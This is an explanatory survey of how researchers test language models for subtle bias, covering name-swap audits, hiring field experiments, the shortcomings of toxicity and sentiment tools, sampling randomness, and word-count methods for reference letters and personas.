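# Testing Language Models for Subtle Bias and Unequal Treatment

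## What unequal treatment by a language model means and how it is tested

Language models are computer systems that write text in reply to a request. People use them to draft letters, get advice and sort job applicants. A model treats people unequally when its answer changes with a person's race, sex, age or similar trait while the rest of the request stays the same, even if the answer contains no rude words. Researchers usually test for this by sending the same request twice, changing only a sign of who the person is, and comparing the replies.

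Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025), in *What's in a Name?*, told GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, that the user wanted to buy a bicycle from a named person, and asked it for an opening offer in dollars. The offers averaged $226 when the seller had a name that Americans associate with White men, such as Hunter Becker, and $61 when the name suggested a Black woman, such as Latoya Washington. Either figure is a civil and fairly plausible answer to a vague question, so a buyer who saw only one would have no reason to complain. Newer models still show such differences. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, found that all four models in their main experiment recommended higher salary targets to men than to equally qualified women.

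### Kinds of unequal treatment

A protected characteristic is a trait on which the law forbids discrimination. For US federal law, *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) lists age, colour, disability, gender identity, national origin, race, religion, sex and sexual orientation.

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means applying a rule that appears neutral but yields worse outcomes for one group, without a sound justification. The standard example of disparate impact is *Griggs v. Duke Power*, in which a power company required a high school diploma for promotion. The Supreme Court ruled against the company because the requirement disproportionately excluded Black employees and the company could not show that a diploma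 mattered for the job.

Researchers also classify unequal treatment by the kind of harm involved. Allocational harm is an unequal distribution of jobs, money, care or other goods, while representational harm lies in how a group or its members are portrayed. Gallegos and colleagues illustrate representational harm with a model's answers to a question about a data engineer. When the engineer was a man, the answer discussed finding useful data sources. When the engineer was a woman, it discussed developing technical skills, as though she did not have them yet. One kind of harm can lead to the other. For example, if a model keeps portraying a woman as a beginner, she may end up with a beginner's job.

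Unequal treatment can also harm people outside the conversation, such as the bicycle seller. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) calls fairness to such people, the ones a system ranks or judges, "third-person" fairness, and fairness to the user "first-person" fairness. It focuses on the user because people may write their own résumés with a chatbot more often than they screen other people's. The older vocabulary doesn't fit advice to users well, because the model only suggests what to ask for and hands out nothing itself. Born and colleagues argue that such advice is a separate route to inequality, in which otherwise identical people learn to pursue different things.

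### Two experiments on human employers

The usual test comes from research on hiring that predates language models. Ordinary employment data cannot settle whether employers discriminate, because employers see things about applicants that researchers do not, and those things could explain any gap between groups. Some researchers sent matched pairs of actors to the same interviews, but no two people match in everything, and the actors knew what the study was for. In a correspondence study, researchers instead send real employers matched fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent identity.

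Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They used Massachusetts birth certificates to find names far more common in one racial group than in the other, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not identify them as Black names. For most advertisements, they sent two stronger and two weaker résumés and randomly gave one résumé in each pair a Black-sounding name, so the two groups of résumés did not differ systematically in anything else.

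Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. This gap of 3.20 percentage points amounts to 50% more callbacks for White-sounding names, about the increase that eight extra years of experience would bring. The difference is much harder to see in individual advertisements. Employers called nobody back for 83% of them, favoured the White-named applicants for 8.4%, and favoured the Black-named applicants for 3.5%. A researcher who looked at a single employer could therefore easily have found no difference, or the opposite one.

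Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), repeated the exercise on a far larger scale, sending 83,643 applications to 11,114 jobs at 108 large firms. Within 30 days the firms contacted 25.1% of White-named and 23.0% of Black-named applicants, a gap of about 2.1 percentage points. White-named applicants were thus about 9% more likely to be contacted, compared with 50% in the earlier study. The relative gap is smaller mostly because these firms contacted about a quarter of all applicants, while the earlier employers called back fewer than a tenth, so a similar gap in points is a smaller share of the contact rate.

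The larger study also compared firms. The 20% of firms with the widest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gap between men and women was close to zero because firms that favoured men offset firms that favoured women. An average of zero is therefore weak evidence that no firm discriminates.

### The same experiment on a model

The design needs almost no change when a language model replaces the employer. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), took real applications for teaching posts in Texas and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four races and two sexes. Gao, Jiang and Yan, in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), used the names from the two field experiments and asked 14 models for a yes or no on each candidate.

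In one respect a model is a better subject than an employer. An employer who received one résumé under two names would notice, which is why Bertrand and Mullainathan had to compare averages over different résumés. A model that starts each conversation without memory of the last can receive the same text word for word, as often as the researcher can pay for. A comparison of answers to prompts that are identical except for a sign of identity is a counterfactual test, and a whole study built from many of them is an audit. The steps are these:

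1. Write the base prompt, with a slot for the person's identity. Salinas and colleagues wrote 42, about purchases, chess matches, elections, sport and hiring.
2. Choose the cue, meaning whatever tells the model the person's group: a stated label, a name, a pronoun, a dialect or earlier conversation. (Different cues can give different results.) It pays to check that the cue registers, since a model that misses it will look perfectly fair. Gaebler and colleagues asked their models to state the race and sex of the invented applicants, and the answers matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time in most cases.
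3. Send every version many times. Salinas and colleagues used 40 names and 100 repetitions, which with 42 prompts makes 168,000 answers.
4. Score the answers. A price is already a number. For verdicts one can count changes, as *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) does with 3,000 short decision scenarios in which a legally or practically irrelevant detail changes; for the three steadiest models between 1.1% and 1.3% of verdicts flipped. A letter or a plan needs a reader, either a person or a second language model that serves as grader.
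5. Compare the scores, with a margin of error.

In symbols, if $x_a$ and $x_b$ are the two versions of the prompt, $Y$ is the model's answer and $s(Y)$ its score, the test estimates

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[s(Y)\mid x_a] - \mathbb{E}[s(Y)\mid x_b],$$

the difference between the average scores that the two versions would get over endlessly many runs.

Audits so far disagree on the sign of $\Delta$. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews several of them. One found the worst advice for Black women's names, another found that hiring and salary recommendations favoured White women's names, and a third, by Vohra and Ravikiran, made 36 planned comparisons and found no difference that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

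### Why one pair of answers proves nothing

That formula uses averages because a model's answer is a random draw from a distribution of possible answers. A model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Each chosen token becomes part of the text and affects the probabilities of later tokens, so one early draw can change the rest of the answer.

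Eloundou and colleagues give an example with the abbreviation "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. Asked for five ECE projects, ChatGPT sometimes suggested education projects and sometimes engineering ones, and the proportions shifted with the user's name. Either user could get either answer. (When the researchers changed "5" to "some", the proportions became the same for both names, which is a warning about how much can hang on one word of the prompt.)

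A single pair of answers is weak evidence of unequal treatment. Suppose a model answers yes 60% of the time for one name and 50% of the time for another. A single pair would favour the first name with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, misleadingly favour the second with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, and otherwise show no difference. A model that answers yes 50% of the time for both names would still give two different answers half the time. With 100 answers per name, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, too large to establish the 10-point gap in the first example. With 1,000 per name, it falls to about 2.2 points, small enough to detect the gap clearly.

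Researchers can turn the randomness down. A setting called temperature, $T$, rescales the model's raw token scores $z_i$ before they become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two possible tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at $T = 1$, a temperature of 0.5 makes them 69% and 31%, and a temperature of 2 makes them 55% and 45%. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token, which changes what a test measures. If a model would say yes to one name 90% of the time and to another 60% of the time, both always get a yes at temperature zero, and the 30-point gap disappears. If the figures are 51% and 49%, one name always gets a yes and the other always gets a no.

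Setting the temperature to zero also does not guarantee the same answer every time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the remaining variation mainly to server load. A busy server processes requests in larger batches, and the batch size changes the order in which the chips add numbers, which changes how the results are rounded. In the company's trial, which *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable* recounts, 1,000 identical requests to one large model produced 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. The problem is worse in models that reason at length before answering, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, because a small rounding difference early on can lead to a different chain of thought. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero and treat every verdict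 as fixed, which is slightly too confident. This probably has little effect on their averages, since they used 24,024 pairs per model and server load should not depend on an applicant's name. The variation matters more in a study that counts flipped verdicts, which needs to measure how often verdicts flip when the same prompt is repeated.

If a model's answer is one word and the provider discloses token probabilities, researchers can compare the probability of "yes" across names without sampling. Many providers disclose only the finished text, however, and the method does not work for a reference letter, where the difference may lie anywhere in several hundred words.

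### What the result is evidence of

A well-run counterfactual test shows how the cue affects one model's response to one prompt. The effect can depend a good deal on the prompt. When Salinas and colleagues described the bicycle and gave its book value as $500, the average offers for all four groups of sellers were between $393 and $396.

The cue also matters, because a name that suggests race may well suggest social class too. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) observes that a name "rarely points to one clean attribute". For this reason, Salinas and colleagues hold that their audit does not directly show disparate treatment. It might help to show disparate impact if the differences lack a justification. Kline and colleagues take the other view of their own experiment, holding that an employer who is swayed by an applicant's perceived race has engaged in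 disparate treatment, whatever the motive.

The evidence on human employers favours Kline and colleagues. Within each group of the same race and sex, they could not detect that one first name did better than another, as one would expect if employers were reacting to race and not to the particular name. Bertrand and Mullainathan likewise found little relation between the callbacks for a name and the education of mothers who gave it. Researchers have to test this separately for a language model. Salinas and colleagues found that Black-sounding names fared worse as a group and that a few unusual names did not drive the result, but the model could still have been reacting to the social class that the names suggest. It is also hard to say what "intent", which disparate treatment requires, would mean for software.

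Comparing outcomes across real applicants measures something different from a name-swapping test. If a model rates the women in an actual pool higher than the men, the women may be better qualified, and only swapping the names can separate that from a preference. However, software that deletes every name before the model reads the application will always pass a name test, and Gaebler and colleagues found that models could still infer race and sex accurately from applications without names or pronouns. Removing names and pronouns also had little effect on the gaps between groups of real applicants. Passing a name test therefore gives limited reassurance about the system as a whole.

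Showing that unequal treatment causes harm in the world requires further evidence. Nobody knows how many buyers would have offered the $61. Eloundou and colleagues say they cannot determine the real-world effects of the differences they measure, and Born and colleagues say that establishing how unequal advice affects careers would require behavioural and long-term evidence. The human studies have a milder version of this gap because they count callbacks rather than jobs or wages.

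Some differences in treatment may be defensible. Salinas and colleagues imagine a model that gives more cautious investment advice to members of racial minorities, who on average have less money to lose. Some of those users might do better financially than they would with identical advice, but they would also be stereotyped and patronised. Salinas and colleagues argue that even a justified difference should result from a deliberate decision that weighs the benefits against these harms, and that nobody can make that decision until someone has measured the difference.

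## Why word lists and toxicity scores miss this kind of bias

A counterfactual test requires a score for every answer, even when the answer is a paragraph of prose. The easiest way to get these scores is with software that developers already use to stop models from insulting people. That software checks each text separately for offensive language, so it is poorly suited to finding unequal treatment.

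### How the automatic measures work

The simplest measure uses a list of words. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes software that either compares each word of an output with a fixed list of harmful words or looks up a bias score for each word. A blocklist stops the model from writing the listed words. A lexicon of hurtful words yields a number, such as the share of outputs that contain at least one of them.

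A toxicity classifier is a model trained on comments labelled by people. It gives a whole text a score between 0 and 1. The best known is Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Jigsaw counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day.

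The two standard toxicity metrics come from Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They cut 100,000 sentences from the web in half, had models continue each first half 25 times, and scored every continuation with Perspective. If $t_{ij}$ is the score of continuation $j$ of prompt $i$, and there are $N$ prompts, the metrics are

$$\text{expected maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j\le 25} t_{ij}$$

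$$\text{toxicity probability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big[\max_{j\le 25} t_{ij}\ge 0.5\Big]$$

One toxicity metric is the average score of the worst of 25 continuations for each prompt. Another is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scores 0.5 or higher. When OpenAI's GPT-3 was given the harmless first halves of sentences, the values were 0.52 and 0.50. If each continuation had a 2.7% chance of being toxic, 25 attempts would produce at least one toxic continuation about half the time, so the second value doesn't mean that half of the model's text was toxic. Both metrics rise with the number of attempts, as *Aya Model* (2024) points out.

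Gehman and colleagues also tried a blocklist on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by setting the probability of every listed swearword and slur to zero. The toxicity probability fell only from 0.48 to 0.43 for harmless prompts and from 0.88 to 0.81 for toxic ones. Word lists therefore miss much of what a classifier counts as toxic, and they are even less able to catch subtler bias.

Sentiment scores measure how positive or negative the language is. A common tool, VADER, looks up a rating for each word, adjusts for context by fixed rules, and returns a number between −1 and 1. But cheerful or neutral language can still portray a person negatively. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (2019), Sheng, Chang and colleagues gave two sentiment tools the sentence "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years", and both rated it neutral.

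Sheng and colleagues proposed a measure called regard, which scores the attitude towards the person described. "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" has positive sentiment but negative regard. A sentence about a man known for his kindness who died alone has negative sentiment but positive regard. The researchers had people label 360 model-written sentences for both measures, with the group's name masked. The two sets of labels correlated at 0.95 in sentences about how others saw a person, but at only 0.70 in sentences about jobs, where the wording is usually neutral and regard depends on the occupation. They then trained a classifier to score regard automatically. It was right a little under 80% of the time, but they had only 212 sentences for training and 30 for the final test.

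*BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) applied these measures on a larger scale. It took the openings of 23,679 Wikipedia sentences about people of different sexes, races, religions, professions and political ideologies, and had language models finish them. The classifiers labelled fewer than 0.5% of the texts toxic, which leaves very few toxic texts to compare between groups.

The other measures conflicted. Sentiment was negative in 6.9% of the texts about male actors and 4.7% of those about female actors, which suggests a bias against men. In GPT-2's texts, however, regard was negative for 27.9% of the men and 33.0% of the women. For the other models, both positive and negative regard were more common for men, so whether these models appear biased against women or men depends on whether one compares positive or negative regard.

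### Two favourable paragraphs

A filter computes a score $f(y)$ for a single text $y$ and accepts the text if the score is below a threshold. Unequal treatment is a difference between what the model wrote about one person and what it wrote, or would have written, about another. A model can therefore treat two groups very differently even if every text it writes passes the filter.

Suppose a manager has identical notes on two engineers. Each led the redesign of a billing system, reduced its errors by 30% and trained two colleagues. The manager asks a model to turn each set of notes into a paragraph for the promotion committee, and gets these (invented) results:

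> Daniel led the redesign of our billing system, which reduced errors by 30%. He also trained two new colleagues. He is ready to run a larger team.

> Maria worked hard on the redesign of our billing system, and everyone loved having her on the project. She was wonderfully patient in training two new colleagues. She will continue to be a great asset in her role.

Neither paragraph contains a word that belongs on a blocklist, and a toxicity classifier should score both near zero. Both are favourable, so a regard classifier should pass them too. A sentiment tool that rates individual words would probably score Maria's paragraph higher, because "loved", "wonderfully" and "great" are positive and "errors" is negative. A reader who compares the two paragraphs can see a bias that these tools miss.

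| In the notes | Daniel's paragraph | Maria's paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Led the redesign | "led" | "worked hard on" |
| Reduced errors by 30% | Stated | Missing |
| Trained two colleagues | Stated | Stated, with praise for her patience |
| Nothing about the next job | Ready for a larger team | Should stay in her role |

The most damaging difference is probably the missing 30%. A word list can only match words that are present, and no software can notice an omission without the notes or the other paragraph to compare against. "Worked hard on" is faint praise, but only because Maria led the project. The last row is a difference in advice, and there the wording can be beyond reproach. GPT-4's $61 offer for the bicycle has no toxicity at all; it is unfair only beside the $226 one. (As with any single pair, the difference between the paragraphs could still be chance.)

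Averaging the scores by group, as Dhamala and colleagues did, does compare the groups, but only on what the tool measures. An average sentiment score over a thousand such pairs might well show a bias against Daniel.

A classifier trained to spot subtle harm in a single text might do better. Dammu, Jung and colleagues (2024) built something close to this in *They are uncultured*. They had eight models write 1,920 conversations in which two colleagues discuss a job applicant of another race or caste. In one, a colleague worries that the applicant "might have trouble communicating" with a mostly White team. Perspective and Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, struggled to detect this kind of harm. GPT-4, with a detailed prompt, agreed with expert labels on 76% to 93% of conversations, depending on the type of harm. Those figures are probably a little too high, because the researchers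 picked the best of 31 prompts using the same 100 labelled conversations.

The result is encouraging for harm that is visible in the text. But these conversations present the applicant's group as a problem, whereas Maria's paragraph refers to her sex only through her name and pronouns. Even a perfect reader who saw only that paragraph would have no grounds to object.

### Harmless text that filters flag

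Filters also flag harmless text. Hartmann and colleagues recount that in Jigsaw's early evaluations, Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic because it named an identity. Later studies found that it disproportionately flagged African American English and reclaimed slurs. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, traces such errors to a heavy reliance on words that name groups. The services flagged harmless descriptions containing words such as "Blacks", "Jews" or "Gays", as well as replies that opposed hate speech, but missed coded hatred that did not name a group.

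These errors can pass into a language model. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) used Perspective to remove every document scoring above 0.05 from a model's training data, which left 22% of the documents. The new model wrote less toxic text, according to both Perspective and human raters. However, 30.2% of the texts that still scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay", and people judged most of the very high-scoring texts to be harmless. The filtering also made the model worse at predicting text, and it introduced a difference in treatment because the damage was greater for tweets in African American English than for those in White-aligned English.

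The same study shows how a classifier can produce a false finding of bias. When Welbl and colleagues had their unfiltered model continue tweets, the toxicity probability was 0.72 after tweets in African American English and 0.59 after tweets in White-aligned English. Human raters gave average toxicity scores of 0.11 and 0.10. With only 100 texts per dialect, the human ratings could have missed a small difference, but they don't support the large one the classifier found.

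### How the settings change the verdict

Even a study that compares groups has to choose its prompts, its measure and the model's generation settings. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2022) varied these choices one at a time. It reported each result as a ratio, usually the average score of texts about women divided by the average for texts about men. A ratio of 1 means the two averages are equal. A ratio above 1 means that texts about women are on average more toxic if the measure is toxicity, or more positive if it is sentiment.

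The ratios below are for GPT-3 generating 10 tokens at temperature 1. One set of prompts is BOLD, and the other consists of short templates such as "The woman is the most".

| Prompts | Toxicity (Detoxify) | Toxicity (Perspective) | Sentiment (VADER) | Sentiment (DistilBERT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD | 1.83 | 0.85 | 1.25 | 0.98 |
| Short templates | 1.22 | 1.30 | 0.98 | 1.39 |

With BOLD prompts, Detoxify scores the texts about women as 83% more toxic than those about men, while Perspective scores them as 15% less toxic. The tools differ this much even though Detoxify was trained on data published by Jigsaw, which develops Perspective. With the short templates, their results are roughly the same. More samples would not resolve the difference on BOLD, because the tools score the same kind of text differently.

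Measured bias also depends on the test settings. In GPT-2's continuations of BOLD prompts, the toxicity ratio between texts about women and texts about men rose from 1.07 to 1.43 as the length grew from 10 to 50 tokens, while the sentiment ratio hardly changed. At 10 tokens, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 made the texts about men more toxic instead. Akyürek and colleagues also found that the gap depended on how many texts they counted. Judged by the most toxic of 20 continuations, texts about Hispanic and Latino Americans were 32% more toxic than texts about European Americans, but the gap was 5% when they averaged the ten most toxic.

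Some of this instability comes from dividing one very small number by another. Texts about Sikhism were 18 times as toxic as texts about Hinduism at 10 tokens and 3.8 times as toxic at 40, but BOLD has only 12 prompts about Hinduism, so one unusual text could change the ratio a lot. Akyürek and colleagues also report no margins of error for most of their ratios. Two of their other findings are harder to dismiss: different tools give conflicting results, and a text can score as toxic without insulting its subject. One continuation that described the rape of a bride scored 0.98, although it didn't criticize her.

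Akyürek and colleagues recommend reporting the results for several prompt sets, tools and settings together, with human ratings of a sample. This at least keeps a researcher from choosing, perhaps by accident, the one combination that shows bias or the one that doesn't.

### Short tests and realistic writing

A developer might accept an unreliable measurement if it at least identified the fairer of two models. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) checked whether short artificial tests can do that, using three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM.

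One short test used sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and asked whom "he" referred to. The other gave the model an occupation followed by "is" and compared how likely male and female words were to come next. For the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, profiles of imaginary users of a product, and paragraphs for people learning English. Lum and colleagues covered 40 occupations, generated at least 30 texts for each, and counted the pronouns in each text to determine whether it was about a man or a woman.

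They calculated the same quantities for both kinds of test. If $d_o$ is the probability of a male result for occupation $o$ minus the probability of a female one, and there are $O$ occupations, two of these are

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_{o} d_o, \qquad \text{neutrality} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_{o} |d_o|$$

A model that makes every engineer a man and every nurse a woman has the worst possible neutrality score, 1, but its skew over those two jobs is 0 because the differences cancel out. A third quantity, stereotype, measures how closely the results follow the actual majority gender in each occupation.

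Among the Llama 2 models, the middle size was the least biased on all three quantities in the short tests. Across the three realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons (three quantities per task). Picking one of the three models at random would be right about three times in nine. The Flan-PaLM models showed a similar pattern. Results also differed across the realistic tasks, so a test on bedtime stories is a poor predictor of bias in user profiles.

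Lum and colleagues acknowledge that seven models from two families, tested for one kind of bias, are a small basis for a general rule. Jin, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation*, found much the same with ten models and more kinds of bias. They adapted a multiple-choice test in which short passages leave open which of two people did something, turning each passage into the start of a story for the model to continue. All ten models wrote stories that leaned towards the stereotype. Their bias scores on the multiple-choice version did not predict how far the stories leaned. The relationship was near zero in English and slightly negative in Korean. Ten models are too few to rule out a weak positive relationship, but these results give developers little reason to expect fairer stories from a model chosen by its multiple-choice score.

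### Graders, and what word lists are still good for

Many researchers now use a language model as the grader. Dammu and colleagues' results suggest that a grader can detect harm in polite language that a word list misses, but graders have weaknesses too.

Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, asked four graders whether each of 3,822 texts took a side or stayed neutral on a stereotyped question about two people, such as which one lacked stamina. They then added typing errors, informal spelling or missing punctuation and asked again. At a realistic level of errors, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 changed about 2% of its verdicts, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, changed up to 12%. Verdicts changed from neutral to biased up to 120 times as often as from biased to neutral, though the imbalance was smaller for the more robust graders. An audit could therefore find a bias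 that isn't there if the texts for one group contain more informal spelling.

Graders also have trouble with reclaimed slurs. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) compared four general language models with four built for moderation on uses of three slurs. Community members had labelled these uses as reclaimed or derogatory. Whether a system was built for moderation explained little about how well it did. Adding explicit definitions to the prompt changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions.

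Like a filter, a grader that judges one text at a time can't detect differences between versions, however capable it is. It needs to compare both versions directly, as in the audit of ChatGPT by Eloundou and colleagues, or score a feature that researchers then compare between groups.

Word lists remain useful for finding slurs and open abuse in millions of outputs at almost no cost. Anyone can inspect a list, and the same list will give the same results on the same text next year. Scores from Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity scorer, were not repeatable in this way because Jigsaw retrained it without numbering the versions. According to Hartmann and colleagues, *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) found that a later version labelled 49% fewer RealToxicityPrompts prompts as toxic, and that rescoring changed the ranking of 37 language models on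 another benchmark.

Counting ordinary words can reveal unequal treatment if the counts are compared between groups. Studies of reference letters count warm and assertive words in this way. Dhamala and colleagues counted words such as "he" and "she" in GPT-2's continuations of sentences about occupations. In science and technology, 127 texts were mainly about men and 17 mainly about women. In healthcare and medicine, 31 were mainly about men and 52 mainly about women.

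## Reference letters, stories and judgements of conduct

The invented paragraph about Maria praised her patience and left out her main result. To find out whether a model does this regularly, a researcher has to measure which traits, roles and abilities it gives people across hundreds of texts. Most studies borrow social psychology's distinction between agentic language, which presents a person as assertive, independent and effective, and communal language, which presents them as kind, helpful and good with others. Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) note in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* that people who write reference letters tend to describe men in agentic terms and women in communal ones, and that agentic candidates generally seem more hireable.

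### Counting warm and assertive words

The simplest measure uses a dictionary for each trait. One list holds agentic words such as "leader", and another holds communal words such as "compassionate". The researcher counts how often the listed words occur in texts about men and in texts about women, then compares the counts with an odds ratio. If a word occurs $y_m$ times among $n_m$ words about men and $y_f$ times among $n_f$ words about women, then

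$$\text{OR} = \frac{y_m/(n_m-y_m)}{y_f/(n_f-y_f)}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the word is more typical of texts about men.

Suppose "confident" makes up 30 of 1,000 adjectives in letters about men and 15 of 1,000 in letters about women (invented counts). The odds are 30/970 and 15/985, and their ratio is 2.03. Researchers usually take the natural logarithm of this ratio, here 0.71, because it treats both directions alike. Swapping the groups changes only the sign of the logarithm, to −0.71, while the ratio itself changes from 2.03 to 0.49.

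The logarithm also has a simple approximate standard error, $\sqrt{1/30+1/15} = 0.32$. Dividing 0.71 by 0.32 gives a z-score of 2.24, above the conventional threshold of 1.96. If the counts were 6 and 3 out of 200 adjectives each, the odds ratio would still be 2.03, but the z-score would be only 1.0. A list of words with high odds ratios is therefore hard to interpret without the counts.

Rare words cause more trouble. A word that occurs three times for one group and never for the other has an infinite odds ratio. A common remedy is to add imaginary occurrences to both groups, at the rate at which the word appears in some larger body of text. If $\alpha_w$ is the number of imaginary occurrences of word $w$, and $\alpha_0$ is the number of imaginary words in total, the log-odds difference between groups $a$ and $b$ is

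$$\delta_w = \ln\frac{y_w^a+\alpha_w}{n^a+\alpha_0-y_w^a-\alpha_w} - \ln\frac{y_w^b+\alpha_w}{n^b+\alpha_0-y_w^b-\alpha_w}$$

$$z_w \approx \frac{\delta_w}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{y_w^a+\alpha_w}+\dfrac{1}{y_w^b+\alpha_w}}}$$

With both $\alpha$ values at zero, this is the calculation for "confident". Now suppose "luminous" occurs three times in 1,000 adjectives about women and never in 1,000 about men, which makes the ratio infinite. If the researcher adds 1,000 imaginary adjectives, including two uses of "luminous", to each group, the difference becomes $\ln(5/1995) - \ln(2/1998) = 0.92$. Its z-score is 1.1, so it could easily be due to chance.

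### Reference letters

Wan and colleagues first had ChatGPT write 120 letters from very short descriptions, such as a 22-year-old female student at UCLA called Kelly. They counted words from nine lists. The odds ratio was 1.18 for agentic words and 0.91 for communal ones, both in the direction the stereotype predicts. For words about professionalism, it was 1.00. These differences are small and come from few letters, and Wan and colleagues give no margins of error.

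Their main experiment was closer to how people use a chatbot. They took biographies from Wikipedia, made a male and a female version of each by swapping names and gendered words, and asked ChatGPT and Alpaca, a small open model, for a letter based on each version. ChatGPT produced 6,028 usable letters and Alpaca 4,228. A classifier then labelled each sentence as agentic or communal, and the researchers compared the share of agentic sentences in letters for men and for women.

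Letters for men were more agentic than letters for women, with a t-statistic of 10.47 for ChatGPT and 8.42 for Alpaca. These values are very strong evidence of a difference, but they don't measure its size, because a t-statistic also grows with the number of letters. If half of ChatGPT's letters were for men, 10.47 corresponds to about 0.27 standard deviations. In a random pair of one man's letter and one woman's, the man's would be more agentic about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. No individual applicant could detect a difference this modest.

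There are reasons to be careful even with that. Wan and colleagues trained the classifier on examples that ChatGPT had written, so it measures agency partly as ChatGPT understands it. The words most typical of each sex are also less tidy than the overall result. In ChatGPT's letters, the adjectives most typical of men included "humble", "generous" and "kind", while the nouns most typical of women included "trailblazer", "force" and "icon". Other words at the top of the lists, such as "actress", "mother" and "father", probably come from the biographies. (Copying is a problem in résumé screening too, where models' stated reasons can simply echo descriptors in the prompt.)

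One way to avoid the problem of copying is to look only at what the model made up. Wan and colleagues used another model to pick out sentences that the biography did not support. The unsupported sentences about women were less agentic than the women's letters as a whole, which Wan and colleagues take as a sign that invention amplifies the bias. But for men, they tested only whether the invented sentences were *more* agentic, and got a p-value of 1.00. A value that high means the difference was strongly in the opposite direction, so the invented sentences about men were also less agentic than their letters as a whole. Perhaps invented sentences in reference letters are warmer than the rest, regardless of the person's gender.

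### Words that mark a group

A dictionary can capture only the stereotypes its compiler thought of. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) looked for a method that needs no list, starting from the linguistic idea of markedness. Speakers tend to name a category when it departs from an assumed default, so American texts mention a person's race more often when the person is not White. Cheng and colleagues treat "White" and "man" as the unmarked defaults and search for words that distinguish other groups from them.

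The procedure has three steps:

1. Ask the model for personas, which are descriptions of imaginary individuals, with prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself."
2. Compute the weighted log-odds and z-score of every word, comparing the group's personas with those of each relevant default. For Asian women, that means one comparison with White personas and another with men's.
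3. Keep the words whose z-score exceeds 1.96 in every comparison.

Cheng and colleagues collected 2,700 personas from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, covering 15 combinations of race and gender. The words that distinguished Black women included "strength", "resilience", "beautiful" and "crown". For Asian women they included "petite", "delicate" and "silky", and for Latina women "vibrant" and "curvaceous". None of the top words had a negative sentiment score. The personas averaged 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for GPT-3.5 on VADER, a sentiment tool that scores text from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive).

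A published list of stereotypes about Black Americans was a poor measure of stereotyping in the same texts. GPT-3.5's White personas contained more words from the list than its Black personas, mainly because the model described people of both races as "tall" and "athletic". The list's insulting words, such as "lazy" and "violent", never appeared.

Cheng and colleagues argue that calling Black women strong becomes harmful through repetition. If nearly every Black woman in a model's stories is resilient, the stories present hardship as her normal condition, and they cite research that links the ideal of the "strong Black woman" to psychological distress. The prompts named a race and a gender and asked for a description, but that alone doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because the prompts for White men did the same and produced personas that read more like plain description. In one GPT-4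 example, the man has pale skin that reddens in the sun if he forgets his sunscreen.

The method has weaknesses. Many of the top words are just the group's label or a synonym, such as "black", "african", "asian" and "latina". Testing thousands of words also produces false alarms. If 2,000 words had no real connection with a group, up to about 50 of them would exceed 1.96 by chance in a single comparison. Requiring a word to pass two comparisons helps with groups such as Black women, but Black personas as a whole are compared only with White personas. A marked word also need not be a stereotype, so someone still has to read the list and decide which words are.

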